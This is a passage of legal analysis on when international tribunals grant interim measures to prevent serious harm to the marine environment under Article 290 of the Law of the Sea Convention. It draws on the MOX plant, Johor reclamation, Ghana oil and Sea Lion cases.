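Suppose a low-lying island state sues an industrial state for failing to control its emissions, and asks the court to bar the industrial state from opening new coal-fired power stations until judgment. Assume that the court has jurisdiction and that the island state is entitled to sue. The industrial state produces 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and the new stations would raise its emissions by a tenth. If the case takes three years, the order would prevent emissions equal to about 0.6 per cent of the world's annual total.

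After 2024 the island state can show that the emissions are pollution, that the sea is part of what they damage, and that the combined emissions of all states are doing serious harm. But the court can restrain only the respondent, and Article 290 allows it to do so "to prevent serious harm". The respondent will reply that 0.6 per cent of one year's emissions makes no detectable difference to any reef, and that the harm will come with or without the order.

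Treves's argument about cumulative effects does not quite fit the island state's case. He was describing successive declines in one stock, each serious because of where the decline was heading. The island state needs to argue that one state's contribution to a serious harm is itself serious. Without a limit, that argument would count the exhaust from a single lorry as serious harm. The island state would have to propose a minimum contribution, and neither the Convention nor the tuna order contains one.

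The tuna case does help answer a simpler version of the respondent's defence, that other states are doing the same. Countries outside the 1993 treaty had considerably increased their catches since 1996, and they could go on fishing whatever the Tribunal decided. As Laing observed, this did not stop the judges from ordering measures. They capped the catches of the three states before them and told those states to make further efforts to reach agreement with the others. Laing doubted that this last instruction would achieve much, because the order used "should" instead of the "shall" needed to create an obligation. The case is still good authority that a court can restrain some contributors when it cannot reach the rest.

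The numbers weaken the comparison. The three caps add up to 11,750 tonnes, and Japan's share was just over half. Holding those three countries to their limits could plausibly slow the decline of a single stock. Even there, Laing found that eminent scientists gave opposite answers on several points, including whether the additional experimental catch would be very significant when combined with the total allowable catch. A state with 2 per cent of world emissions has a much stronger case that its own contribution is insignificant.

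The Tribunal could also use catch limits the parties had once agreed on as a baseline, so it did not have to decide how many tuna each country deserved. There is no agreed allocation of emissions among all states. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each state sets its own target, and a court might hold a respondent to the target it had announced, which would be the closest parallel to the tuna caps. But this would not help the island state if the new power stations fitted within the target, and it would barely constrain a state that had set itself an easy one.

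Carbon dioxide emitted this year will affect the sea for centuries, so most of the damage will come long after any judgment. Laing agreed with Australia's counsel that the activity causing the harm has to be imminent, but not necessarily the harm itself. On that view, the island state can point to the date the stations open. It can add that a power station, once running, is likely to run for decades, so an order lasting three years could prevent far more than three years of emissions. The respondent can reply that the final judgment could still close the stations. But a government might not in practice close plants that supply its cities, and a court could reasonably take that into account.

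The island state also has a strong argument that if every emitter can avoid an order by pointing to its small share, the environmental ground will be useless against a harm that reaches the whole ocean. The Tribunal has held that states must take all necessary measures against this pollution, and that duty would mean little if each state could argue that its own efforts would make no difference. The argument is a good reason for a court to find a breach in its final judgment, where it has to decide only whether the respondent did what the Convention required, however small its contribution. It is less persuasive at the interim stage, because an order under the environmental ground has to prevent serious harm, and an order against a small contributor may prevent hardly any.

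Under the present wording, a request to restrain one ordinary state's emissions would probably fail, more because of the word "prevent" than the word "serious". A request against one of the largest emitters would have a better chance, because a state responsible for a quarter of the world's emissions could not plausibly call its share trivial. An applicant might also bring parallel cases against several large emitters, if the court had jurisdiction over each. The chances would be better still against a source of local harm, such as an offshore gas well leaking beside a reef, because the court would not have to divide the damage among contributors and stopping the leak would prevent most of it.

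## Urgency and proof when the science is disputed

A case is easy when neither side can deny the harm, as when a gas well leaks beside a reef. More often, one state predicts damage, the other denies that it will happen, and the judges have a few weeks to decide whether to act on the prediction. The applicant has to show how likely and how grave the harm is, and that it will come before another body can act. Likelihood and gravity are largely scientific questions, while urgency depends mostly on dates, which favour the respondent under Article 290(5).

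### The short window in Article 290(5)

Mensah reads paragraph 5 strictly, counting harm only if it will occur before the arbitrators take office, which is usually within a few months. He also assumes that the harm must be irreversible, though the environmental ground does not require this.

The effect of a short window depends on the kind of danger. If a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of an accident is nearly 5 per cent over five years of litigation but about 0.2 per cent over ten weeks. The plant is just as dangerous, but with the shorter window the applicant can point to only a twenty-fifth of the risk. Gradual declines raise the same difficulty, which is why Treves needed his argument about cumulative effects in the tuna case.

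An applicant does better if it can identify one step that the respondent will take before the arbitral tribunal is in place and could not later undo. In paragraph 64 of *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS defined urgency by asking whether action "causing serious harm to the marine environment" was likely in that period. On that wording, which helps the applicant, the act has to fall within the period but the damage can follow later. Mensah's version requires the damage itself to fall within it.

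### Ireland's request in 2001

The MOX plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea, was built to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium dioxide and uranium dioxide. The material came mainly from THORP, a reprocessing plant on the same site. The United Kingdom authorised the MOX plant on 3 October 2001, and the state-owned operator planned to start it on or around 20 December.

Ireland began arbitration on 25 October. On 9 November it asked the Tribunal to suspend the authorisation and to stop related shipments of radioactive material through British waters. It argued that once plutonium entered the plant, some discharges into the sea would follow, with irreversible consequences, and the danger from leaks, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks would grow greatly. It also called the commissioning of the plant a "near-irreversible step", because stopping the supply of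 plutonium would not by itself restore the earlier position. This last argument suited the short period at issue well, because the plant would start in December whatever happened to the Irish Sea over the following decades.

The United Kingdom replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm. It said the operator could reverse the commissioning, though with technical and financial difficulty. It assured the Tribunal that commissioning would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material to or from Sellafield, that the plant would export no fuel before October 2002, and that until then THORP would import no spent fuel under contracts for conversion at the MOX plant. It also hoped to agree on the arbitrators soon, which would have made the wait for an arbitral tribunal even shorter.

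On 3 December, twenty-four days after the request, the Tribunal refused the suspension. It explained why in one sentence, paragraph 81, saying that the urgency of the situation did not require the measures Ireland wanted "in the short period before the constitution of the Annex VII arbitral tribunal".

The judges did not say whether they thought that the discharges were too small, that the damage would come too late, that the operator could reverse the commissioning, or that the assurances were enough. The assurances can explain only part of the refusal, since they covered shipments but not the discharges. In a separate opinion published with the order (ITLOS, 2001), Treves called it regrettable that the Tribunal had not been more explicit. Anderson, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, agreed with the refusal but thought the order's findings on serious harm to the marine environment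 did not go far enough. Mensah (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, attributed his vote to the facts as the parties had presented them.

The Tribunal instead unanimously ordered both states to consult at once, exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor those effects and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. Each had to report by 17 December, three days before the planned start. This order is hard to reconcile with paragraph 81, because Article 290(5) allows measures only when urgency requires them. The judges must have thought that talks were urgent but a halt was not. They based the measure on rights arising from the duty to cooperate, so it belongs under the rights ground at least as much as the environmental one.

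In a joint declaration defending the order, seven of the judges (Caminos, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2001) considered cooperation the most effective measure available, and hoped the talks would lead to "a common understanding of the scientific evidence". This is sensible, because judges who cannot settle a scientific dispute in under a month can at least make the state that holds the data share it. But Ireland had wanted the answers before the plant started, and the order did not delay the start.

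### The arbitrators' answer in 2003

The arbitral tribunal took office in February 2002, with Mensah presiding. In June 2003 it suspended the main case because the European Court of Justice might have exclusive jurisdiction over such disputes between two members of the European Community. It offered to consider interim measures, and Ireland requested them on 16 June. Ireland asked the tribunal to stop all liquid waste from the MOX plant from entering the Irish Sea, and to limit the plant's discharges into the air, and all of THORP's discharges, to their 2002 levels.

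The arbitrators were acting under paragraph 1, so the short window no longer applied and they could consider everything up to the final decision. They accepted that the suspension had probably delayed that decision. If time had been Ireland's only problem in 2001, its request should have done better in 2003.

Ireland's argument about serious harm to the marine environment failed again, but this time the tribunal gave reasons. In Order No. 3 of 24 June in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003), the arbitrators considered the marine environment first, as "a special consideration", and dealt with Ireland's rights separately. They treated "serious" as a threshold (paragraph 55), so a tribunal has no power to act on the environmental ground when the harm falls below it. They held that, on the evidence so far, Ireland had not established that any harm from the plant before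 the final decision would reach that level.

Ireland's own attorney general did much to weaken its case by accepting that the level of discharges from the plant was "not of a significant magnitude". The liquid waste came from ancillary work such as cleaning and sanitary operations, and it contained small quantities of radioactive substances. Ireland answered that these substances persist. The arbitrators agreed that some have an "extremely long half-life", although their two examples, caesium-137 and plutonium-241, have half-lives of only about thirty and fourteen years. Ireland could therefore show that harmful substances would enter the sea, but not that there would be enough of them to cause serious harm.

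The rights ground did not help Ireland either. The arbitrators had far more written material than the Tribunal had seen in 2001, but they reached the same conclusion about the discharges. They also observed that Ireland could have asked them for further measures at any time since they took office. Ireland weakened its claim of urgency by waiting sixteen months, until the arbitrators raised the possibility themselves.

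In paragraph 52, the arbitrators wrote that harm "which may be caused" after the final decision is a matter for the merits. This could cause trouble in a later case, because the sentence could refer either to when a pollutant is discharged or to when it does damage. A pollutant discharged in 2003 can still be doing damage in 2030. The first reading would let an applicant count all the damage that follows from the discharge, while the second would exclude most of it. Given the quantities involved, the arbitrators did not have to choose. The first reading is much better, because the second would make the most persistent pollutants the hardest to stop.

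The MOX orders are also weak authority on unlikely disasters. Ireland raised accidents and terrorism in 2001, but the Tribunal made no specific finding about either. In 2003 Ireland asked for information and joint emergency planning to address those dangers, not a halt. The arbitrators' decision concerned small, routine discharges that nobody denied.

The arbitrators affirmed the 2001 measure, which both states accepted was still in force. They found that cooperation had increased since 2001 but had not always been as timely or effective as it could have been. A court may therefore judge urgency over a few months and still make an order that lasts for years. Later in 2003 the arbitrators suspended the case again until the European Court had ruled, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 4* (2003) records. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Mox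 Plant Case (Ireland v United Kingdom), Procedural Order No. 6* (2008) ended the case, and no tribunal under the Convention ever decided whether the plant was harming the Irish Sea.

### The M/V "Louisa" and a warning without an order

Spain had detained the Louisa, a ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in a criminal investigation. A Spanish court had charged several people with damaging Spain's historical heritage and with a related arms offence. Saint Vincent sued in November 2010 and asked the Tribunal to order the ship's release. It argued, among other things, that leaving the ship docked in El Puerto de Santa María posed a "definite threat to the environment". Spain replied that the port authorities were continuously monitoring the ship, including the fuel still on board, and had an up-to-date plan for accidents in the port and the surrounding bay.

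In ITLOS's *The M/V "Louisa" Case* (2010), the judges found no real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights. They made no equivalent finding about the sea, but they recalled the duty in Article 192 and wrote in paragraph 77 that both states "should" act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to it. They recorded Spain's assurances and voted 17 to 4 against prescribing any measures. International Law Observer (2010), a legal blog, called the order "pretty insipid".

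Paragraph 77 is not binding as a provisional measure. Article 290(6) requires the parties to comply with measures that a court prescribes, and the Tribunal had just declined to prescribe any. The judges also used the word "should", which Laing had criticised in the tuna order for creating no obligation.

The Louisa judges probably chose this course deliberately. Anderson had recommended much the same in the MOX plant case in 2001, where he would have refused all the measures and encouraged further contacts only in the reasoning. He took the model from the Great Belt case, a dispute between Finland and Denmark over a bridge, and the Louisa judges' sentence refusing measures follows the International Court's wording in that case almost exactly. Alberto Székely, whom Ireland had chosen to sit in the MOX case, saw the drawback. The majority had left its paragraphs on cooperation and caution out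 of the operative part, the part that binds. In his opinion, which ITLOS (2001) also published with the MOX order, Székely asked how the United Kingdom was supposed to read those paragraphs, which he would have put in the operative part.

A remark of this kind is much less useful to an applicant than an order, but it can still have indirect effects. Spain already owed the duty in Article 192, and after the order it could hardly claim that it had not been warned about the fuel. Its recorded assurances also gave Saint Vincent a standard for judging Spain's conduct. If the port authorities had stopped monitoring the ship, Saint Vincent could have returned to the Tribunal with new facts and shown that Spain had broken its promise.

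The judges warned the parties about the danger but did not act on it. They probably thought the risk was too small to justify a binding measure but saw no disadvantage in advising care. The Tribunal's rules let it prescribe measures that nobody has requested, so it could have left the ship in Spanish hands and ordered Spain to pump out the fuel. But it would first have had to find a risk of serious harm, and Saint Vincent seems to have offered little evidence of one.

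### Burden, standard and experts

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, while the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, attached to the International Court's judgment on Uruguay's works along the River Uruguay, treats them as separate topics, and they should also be kept apart here.

The orders place the burden of proof on the state requesting measures. The MOX arbitrators held in paragraph 41 that Ireland had to establish that the circumstances justified the measures. A chamber of the Tribunal likewise found Côte d'Ivoire's evidence of environmental risk insufficient when it sought to stop Ghana's offshore drilling in 2015.

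Ireland had tried to reverse the burden of proof in 2001. It argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise, and that the principle could also inform the Tribunal's assessment of urgency. The Tribunal never ruled on whether the principle applied. The statement in paragraph 75 of its order that the principle "has no application" on the facts is the judges' summary of the British argument, though it is easily mistaken for a ruling.

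Placing the whole burden of proof on the applicant is a practical problem because the respondent often has the data. In 2003 Ireland was still asking for monthly figures on each radioactive substance that the two plants discharged, and for safety reports on the site. A court could leave the burden on the applicant but draw conclusions against a respondent that withholds information only it has.

How probable the harm must be is less settled. In the 2001 MOX order, the judges asked whether harmful action was "likely", which in ordinary English suggests a better than even chance. By 2010 the test for the rights ground was a "real and imminent risk", and a risk can be real at well below even odds. In his opinion on the MOX case, Wolfrum (2001) wrote that future developments need not be certain and that "probability is sufficient", but he was discussing the parties' rights and gave no figure.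 The MOX order's "likely" is the most direct statement in these orders of the standard for serious harm to the sea.

Under Article 289 of the Convention, a court hearing a dispute that involves scientific or technical matters may choose at least two experts, in consultation with the parties, to sit with it without a vote. It can do so even if neither party asks. Neither bench in the MOX case mentioned the article. In the Louisa case, the only expert who testified was called by Saint Vincent and cross-examined by Spain.

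Lack of time is the likely reason. The MOX arbitrators received Ireland's request, heard four days of argument and issued their order within eight days, and no expert could have produced an independent study of the Irish Sea in that time. But two radiation specialists on the bench could have told them within an afternoon which of the parties' figures were really in dispute. The parties, however, may never learn what such experts advised, and so may be unable to challenge it.

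### "Prudence and caution" and the precautionary approach

Under the precautionary approach, which states endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Tribunal's phrase "prudence and caution" seems to express the same idea more diplomatically. If so, the Tribunal has, without saying so, applied a lower standard of proof to environmental harm since 1999.

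The tuna case is the best support for this view. The judges ordered measures even though they admitted that they could not conclusively assess the science. Treves thought at the time that only a precautionary approach could explain the finding of urgency, and he regretted that the tribunal did not say so in its order.

The Tribunal's orders are harder to explain. In the case brought by Australia and New Zealand in 1999, the phrase accompanied binding catch limits. In Ireland's case in 2001, it accompanied an order to exchange information that did not halt the disputed activity, and in Saint Vincent's case in 2010, it accompanied no measures. Each time, the judges used the phrase to tell the parties how to behave, not to explain how they had weighed the evidence.

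The facts better explain the different results. Everyone in the tuna case agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history, so the only uncertainty was whether Japan's extra fishing would make things worse. In the MOX case, the parties did not agree that there was any such damage. On this evidence, precaution can help an applicant that has already shown serious harm to what it wants to protect but cannot yet prove how much the respondent is adding. It has not yet helped an applicant that still has to show that serious harm is coming.

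### When the harm cannot be undone

Some lawyers would go further and lower the standard whenever the harm is irreversible, because a court that wrongly refuses measures can never correct its mistake. If it wrongly grants them, the respondent usually loses time and money.

Suppose that a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *H*, that an order would prevent it entirely, and that a needless order would cause the respondent a loss *C*. A court that wants to minimise the expected loss should then act when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to the ordinary meaning of "likely". If the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless order, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at ninety-nine times it falls to 1 per cent.

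The reply is that the applicant supplies the estimate of *H*. A state that predicts the permanent death of a sea can make the loss so large that a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to justify an order, and no respondent can disprove a chance that small. Any coastal state could then stop a neighbour's power station with a frightening enough prediction. A halt can also do lasting damage, so *C* is not always just money.

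This is a serious objection to using the formula alone, but it does not justify demanding the same likelihood for every kind of harm. A court could first require evidence that the other side's scientists can test, including an explanation of how the damage would occur and some basis for the estimate of its likelihood. Only claims that met this requirement would qualify for a lower threshold of likelihood. Article 290 leaves room for this because it sets a minimum gravity by requiring "serious" harm, but sets no minimum probability.

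Ireland's complaint about routine discharges failed because the discharges were small rather than uncertain, so a lower threshold would not have helped. It might have helped with the risk of an accident or an attack, but Ireland would have needed some estimate of the chance of a large release and of how much of the Irish Sea it would contaminate. The United Kingdom had assured the Tribunal that the security risks were negligible, and it held the assessments behind that assurance. In 2003 Ireland asked for the results of the reviews that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the arbitrators decided that no further order on information was required at that stage.

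## What a tribunal can order, and when a halt does harm

Article 290 lets judges prescribe any measures they consider appropriate. When they are unsure of the evidence, they can therefore order something between stopping an activity and leaving it alone, as they often have in environmental cases. How strong the evidence should have to be depends partly on the measure. If a court orders two states to exchange data about a danger that turns out not to exist, neither loses much, but closing an oil field for three years because of the same mistake could be ruinous.

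### From exchanging data to stopping work

The measures available to a court run roughly as follows, from the least intrusive to the most:

- An order to exchange information leaves the activity untouched. The respondent gives up some secrecy and little else.
- An order to monitor makes a state measure what the activity is doing to the sea while the work goes on.
- A joint expert study brings in people whom the respondent does not control, and their findings may later count against it.
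- A bar on new activity lets existing operations continue but stops the respondent from expanding them.
- A full suspension stops everything until the judgment, or until the court lifts it.

The catch limits in the tuna case were moderately strict, since they let the fleets go on fishing but capped their catch. An order's burden also depends on how long it lasts, so a month's suspension may harm a respondent less than a year-long bar on expansion. No court has yet fully suspended an activity because of the danger it posed to the sea.

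The Tribunal can order a milder measure than the applicant wants because Article 89(5) of its rules lets it depart from the request in whole or in part. It can also bind the applicant, as it did when it capped the catches of Australia and New Zealand, the applicants, along with Japan's. NORI, the mining contractor, asked for an immediate suspension of the Seabed Authority's inquiry, but the Seabed Disputes Chamber let the inquiry continue under rules of due process. According to Transnational Dispute Management, the Chamber also told the Authority to give NORI information about its procedures.

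This flexibility could be unfair to a state that ends up bound by a measure nobody discussed at the hearing. The judges have mostly avoided the problem by ordering a smaller version of what the applicant wanted, or something the respondent had already offered. Singapore, for example, had offered a lot by the time the Tribunal ruled on its land reclamation.

### Land reclamation in the Straits of Johor

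Singapore was building new land in and around the Straits of Johor, which separate it from Malaysia. Malaysia claimed that the works infringed its rights there, and on 5 September 2003 it asked the Tribunal for provisional measures. The Tribunal issued its order on 8 October. Its press release, *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (ITLOS, 2003), gives the reasoning and the full list of measures.

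The parties had to have an arbitral tribunal in place by 9 October, one day later. Singapore argued that such a short wait made provisional measures unnecessary. The judges answered that they could order measures at any time before the arbitrators took office, and that nothing in Article 290 limited those measures to that period. An order made on the last possible day can therefore remain in force for years.

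The judges also seem to have assessed the danger over the longer period. For Tuas, one of the disputed sites, they asked whether Malaysia's rights risked irreversible damage while the arbitrators considered the merits, and found that Malaysia had not shown this. The longer period favours applicants more than the short one the judges had applied in the MOX order of 2001. The two orders are hard to reconcile, and later litigants can cite whichever helps their case.

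Malaysia was most worried about Area D at Pulau Tekong, where Singapore was reclaiming land from the sea. At the hearing, Singapore promised to take no irreversible step towards building a protective stone facing (a revetment) around Area D until independent experts had finished a study, which the two states would jointly sponsor and pay for. The Tribunal then found that the works "may have adverse effects on the marine environment". It held that prudence and caution therefore required both states to set up ways of exchanging information and assessing those effects.

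The judges voted unanimously for these measures. Malaysia and Singapore had to establish a group of independent experts promptly and agree on its terms of reference. The group had up to a year from the date of the order to determine the effects of the reclamation and propose ways to deal with any adverse ones. It also had to prepare an interim report on the infilling at Area D as soon as possible. Each state had to report on its compliance by 9 January 2004. Tomka and Hernández note that the Tribunal extended the reporting duty so that the arbitrators would also receive the reports.

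This arrangement avoids the shortage of time that hampered the judges in the MOX case, who had a month to consider the science. The experts had a year and would deal with the most contentious site first. A reluctant respondent could still have stalled over the terms of reference, but the deadline ran from the date of the order, not from the day the experts started work. Malaysia and Singapore settled the dispute in 2005, after the experts had reported.

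The Tribunal also directed Singapore not to carry out its reclamation in ways that "might cause" irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment, taking particular account of the experts' reports. Singapore could keep working, but at its own risk. If the experts had warned that part of the works would badly damage the strait and Singapore had gone ahead, it could hardly have denied breaching the order. Until the experts reported, though, Singapore itself had to judge which ways of working were safe.

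The "adverse effects" that the Tribunal thought possible at Johor might well not have met the threshold of "serious" harm that the MOX arbitrators had applied less than four months earlier. The best defence of the order is that the judges commissioned a study to find out how bad the effects would be. If that defence is right, a court can order mild measures because serious harm is possible, and apply the stricter test only to measures that stop the work.

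### Ghana's oil wells

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire disagreed about their maritime boundary, and Ghana was drilling for oil in the disputed area. In December 2014 they agreed to submit the dispute to a special chamber of the Tribunal. The chamber had all its members by 12 January 2015, according to Bankes (2015), in *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures with Respect to Oil and Gas*. So the short window of Article 290(5) did not apply when Côte d'Ivoire asked for measures on 27 February.

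According to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015), Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to suspend all oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area, grant no new permits, and prevent its exploration data from being used to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. It also wanted Ghana to preserve the continental shelf and the waters above it, and to take no unilateral action that might harm Côte d'Ivoire's rights or aggravate the dispute. Argentina seems to have drawn on this list. MercoPress reported that Argentina's 2026 requests over the Sea Lion project also included a halt, a bar on new permits and a ban on using exploration data against it.

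In its order of 25 April 2015, the chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had not adequately supported its allegation that Ghana's activities created an imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment. *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* records one of its arguments, that Ghana's legislation did not meet international standards for exploiting marine resources in disputed areas. Lax rules may make accidents more likely over the years, but they are weak evidence that one is imminent. A record of spills or a well showing signs of failure would have been much more persuasive.

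The claim about rights succeeded. The chamber reasoned that drilling would permanently alter a seabed that the final judgment might give to Côte d'Ivoire, and that no payment could restore it. It found an imminent risk of irreparable prejudice but refused to suspend all activity in the area. It barred new drilling and let Ghana continue work where it had already drilled. Ghana also had to stop anyone from using its unpublished exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment.

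The chamber also ordered Ghana to monitor all its activities in the area strictly and continuously to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and ordered both states to take all necessary steps to prevent such harm. It imposed these duties even though Côte d'Ivoire had not proved its environmental case.

The likely explanation is in paragraph 41 of the order, where the chamber said it could prescribe measures only if it found a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights. Côte d'Ivoire had shown such a risk to the seabed it claimed. That entitled the chamber to act, and it could then add any duties it thought appropriate, including duties to protect the water. In the "Louisa" case no right was at risk, so the Tribunal could only issue a warning to protect the sea.

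If other courts follow this pattern, an applicant with no threatened right of its own will struggle to get any order. Paragraph 41 is also hard to reconcile with the word "or" in Article 290(1).

The order's duty to prevent serious harm added little, because the Convention already required both states to protect the sea. But the monitoring duty was more specific, and if Ghana had breached the order, Côte d'Ivoire could have complained without first proving a breach of the Convention.

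### Why the chamber let work on the wells continue

The chamber refused a full suspension because it would have risked considerable financial loss for Ghana and the companies holding its concessions. A suspension could also have seriously endangered the marine environment, in particular because equipment would deteriorate. Steel corrodes in seawater, and an unmaintained well may eventually leak.

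When the chamber issued its order, Ghana's TEN oil project was more than 55 per cent complete. Petroleum Review's *ITLOS rejects Côte d'Ivoire's request for suspension of E&P in disputed zone* reported that all ten wells needed for first oil, expected in mid-2016, had been drilled. This helps explain why the chamber distinguished between old and new wells. Drilling a new well would have permanently altered the seabed. The existing wells had already done so, and Ghana could pay for any oil it took from them if it lost the case.

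In a separate opinion, Thomas Mensah, whom Ghana had chosen as a judge for this case, went further than the chamber's stated reasons, which relied on the burden and danger of stopping. The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015) quotes a passage in which he read the order as recognising that Ghana's activities were reasonable and as taking account of Ghana's contention that Côte d'Ivoire had long known of them and acquiesced. In September 2017 the chamber drew a boundary that left the TEN fields with Ghana. A full suspension would therefore have held up the project for more than two years to protect a claim that failed, although the judges could not have known that in 2015.

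The chamber applied a stricter standard to the danger of drilling than to the danger of stopping. Côte d'Ivoire had to show an imminent risk of serious harm, while it was enough that a suspension "could" harm the sea. This has some logic, because serious harm is a condition of the court's power to act on the environmental ground, whereas the effects of a halt bear only on whether the measure is appropriate. But almost any industrial plant deteriorates if its operators abandon it, so most respondents could make Ghana's argument.

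A court can often answer that argument by changing the terms of the halt. It could suspend production but require crews to keep maintaining the equipment, or give the operator several months to seal the wells safely. The respondent would still lose money, and the court would have to weigh that loss separately.

The calculation in the previous section must also include any danger the halt itself creates. Suppose an activity has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of $100 million, and a needless halt would cost the respondent $10 million. The expected loss is $20 million if the work goes on and $8 million if it stops, so the court should stop it. If stopping also creates a 15 per cent chance of a $100 million spill, the expected loss from a halt rises to $23 million and the court should refuse. A careful shutdown that cut the chance of a spill to 5 per cent would lower that loss to $13 million,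 and the halt would again be the better choice.

Under the chamber's reasoning, a state that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to build quickly. The more wells it has drilled by the hearing, the more a halt will cost and the more equipment will deteriorate. An applicant can respond by going to court early, but then the harm may look too remote to be urgent. A court could reduce this weakness in the case law by giving less weight to costs that the respondent incurred after learning of the dispute.

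A freeze can hurt the party that asked for it. In late June 2026, before the hearing in its case, NORI asked the President of the Seabed Disputes Chamber to issue a direction preserving the effect of any order the Chamber might make. On 29 June the President called on the parties to avoid measures that might hinder such an order. According to ITLOS, the Authority replied that these terms were extremely broad, and that its technical commission had been advised to suspend work on NORI's own application to extend its exploration contract.

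NORI had wanted to stop the inquiry but not the extension, so it asked the Chamber to clarify whether the direction prevented the Authority from approving the application. The Chamber's members backed the President and expected the parties to implement the direction in good faith. If this was a misunderstanding, a direction that named the steps the Authority had to avoid would probably have prevented it.

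### Promises instead of orders

An undertaking is a formal promise to the court. If a respondent promises not to take the disputed step before judgment, the risk may no longer be imminent, and the court may not need to order anything. Such promises can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop its atmospheric nuclear tests, and it ended the cases brought by Australia and New Zealand without deciding whether the tests were lawful.

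Undertakings have practical advantages. The respondent knows what it can deliver, and its government may find it easier to volunteer a delay than to accept one ordered by foreign judges. The applicant gets some protection without having to prove that serious harm is coming.

But a state chooses the wording of its own promise. Singapore promised to take no irreversible step on the revetment at Area D but made no similar promise about the infilling, which could have gone far enough to leave the first promise with little effect. The Tribunal noticed this gap and ordered the two states to consult on temporary measures at Area D, including suspending or adjusting the infilling if necessary, so that Singapore could still keep its commitments.

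It also ordered them to "implement the commitments noted in this Order", so Singapore would have breached a binding measure if it had broken its word. This is much safer for an applicant than merely recording a promise, as the Tribunal did with assurances in the MOX and "Louisa" cases. A recorded promise may still bind the state that made it, but the applicant has no order to enforce and may have to make a new request.

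A court without jurisdiction cannot order a party to keep a promise. El Litoral's *El Tribunal del Mar rechazó el pedido para frenar la explotación petrolera* (2026) points out that in November 2026 the Tribunal recorded British assurances about the timing of the Sea Lion project without making them binding measures. Eurasia Review's *The Sea Lion Order* warns that the value of a promise depends on the government that gave it.

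### Orders involving the environmental ground

No order so far rests on the environmental ground alone. The Johor order comes closest, because the Tribunal cited possible damage to the marine environment to justify the exchange of information and the assessment of effects. But it did not find that serious harm was likely, and its direction to Singapore protected Malaysia's rights as well as the sea. A court could rely on the wording of Article 290 to protect the sea alone, but it would have no clear precedent.

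The table lists the main orders in which an applicant pleaded danger to the marine environment or the judges mentioned the environmental ground.

| Year | Activity | What the applicant asked for | What the court ordered | Ground that carried the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna | An immediate end to the experiments and a limit on Japan's catch | Catch limits for all three states; restrictions on later experiments | Both grounds together |
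| 2001 | United Kingdom's MOX plant (the Tribunal) | Suspension of the plant's authorisation and an end to related shipments | Consultation, exchange of information and monitoring | Mainly rights, through the duty to cooperate |
| June 2003 | United Kingdom's MOX plant (the arbitrators) | No liquid waste from the plant; limits on other discharges; more information and cooperation | Confirmation of the 2001 measure, with no new limits on discharges | No new measure on either ground |
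| October 2003 | Singapore's land reclamation | Measures against the works, with information, a chance to comment and negotiations | Joint expert study, exchange of information, and a direction not to cause serious harm | Both, with the environment prominent |
| 2010 | Spain's detention of the "Louisa" | Release of the ship | Nothing; a non-binding call for prudence and caution | None |
| 2015 | Ghana's oil drilling | Suspension of all oil activity and a bar on new permits | No new drilling; monitoring; a duty to prevent serious harm | Rights; environmental claim not proved |
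| July 2026 | The Seabed Authority's inquiry into NORI | Suspension of the inquiry | Due process and information about procedures | Rights; environmental ground only mentioned |
| November 2026 | United Kingdom's Sea Lion oil project | A halt, no new permits and no use of exploration data against Argentina | Nothing | None; no prima facie jurisdiction |

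## Who may ask, and the jurisdiction they need

Argentina lost the Sea Lion case before the judges considered whether the oil project endangered the sea. The marine environment matters to every state, but only a party to a dispute can invoke serious harm to it as a ground for provisional measures, and the court must at least appear to have jurisdiction over that dispute. A government that foresees a disaster outside its own waters must therefore bring a case before it can request measures.

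To ask for provisional measures, a state needs both jurisdiction and standing. Jurisdiction depends on whether the respondent has accepted that the court may decide this kind of dispute, and standing depends on whether the applicant is entitled to complain about the breach. Argentina failed on jurisdiction. A distant state suing over the same oil field might do better on jurisdiction, but it would have to explain what interest it had in the matter.

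### The Sea Lion case

Argentina and the United Kingdom both claim the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas and the United Kingdom governs. The Sea Lion oil field, north of the islands, has estimated reserves of 1.7 billion barrels. An Israeli company and a British one decided in December 2025 to develop it, and they expect the first oil in early 2028.

On 28 September 2026 Argentina notified the United Kingdom that it was starting arbitration. The notice included a request for provisional measures, as ITLOS's *Case concerning hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026) records. Argentina took the request to the Tribunal on 13 October, just after the end of the two weeks that Article 290(5) gives the parties to agree on a court.

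Its case had four parts, which MercoPress set out at the time. Argentina argued that the United Kingdom, by unilaterally authorising exploration and exploitation, had breached its duties:

- to respect Argentina's sovereignty and sovereign rights over the waters;
- to refrain from unilateral measures in an area subject to a dispute about decolonisation;
- to protect the marine environment;
- to settle disputes peacefully.

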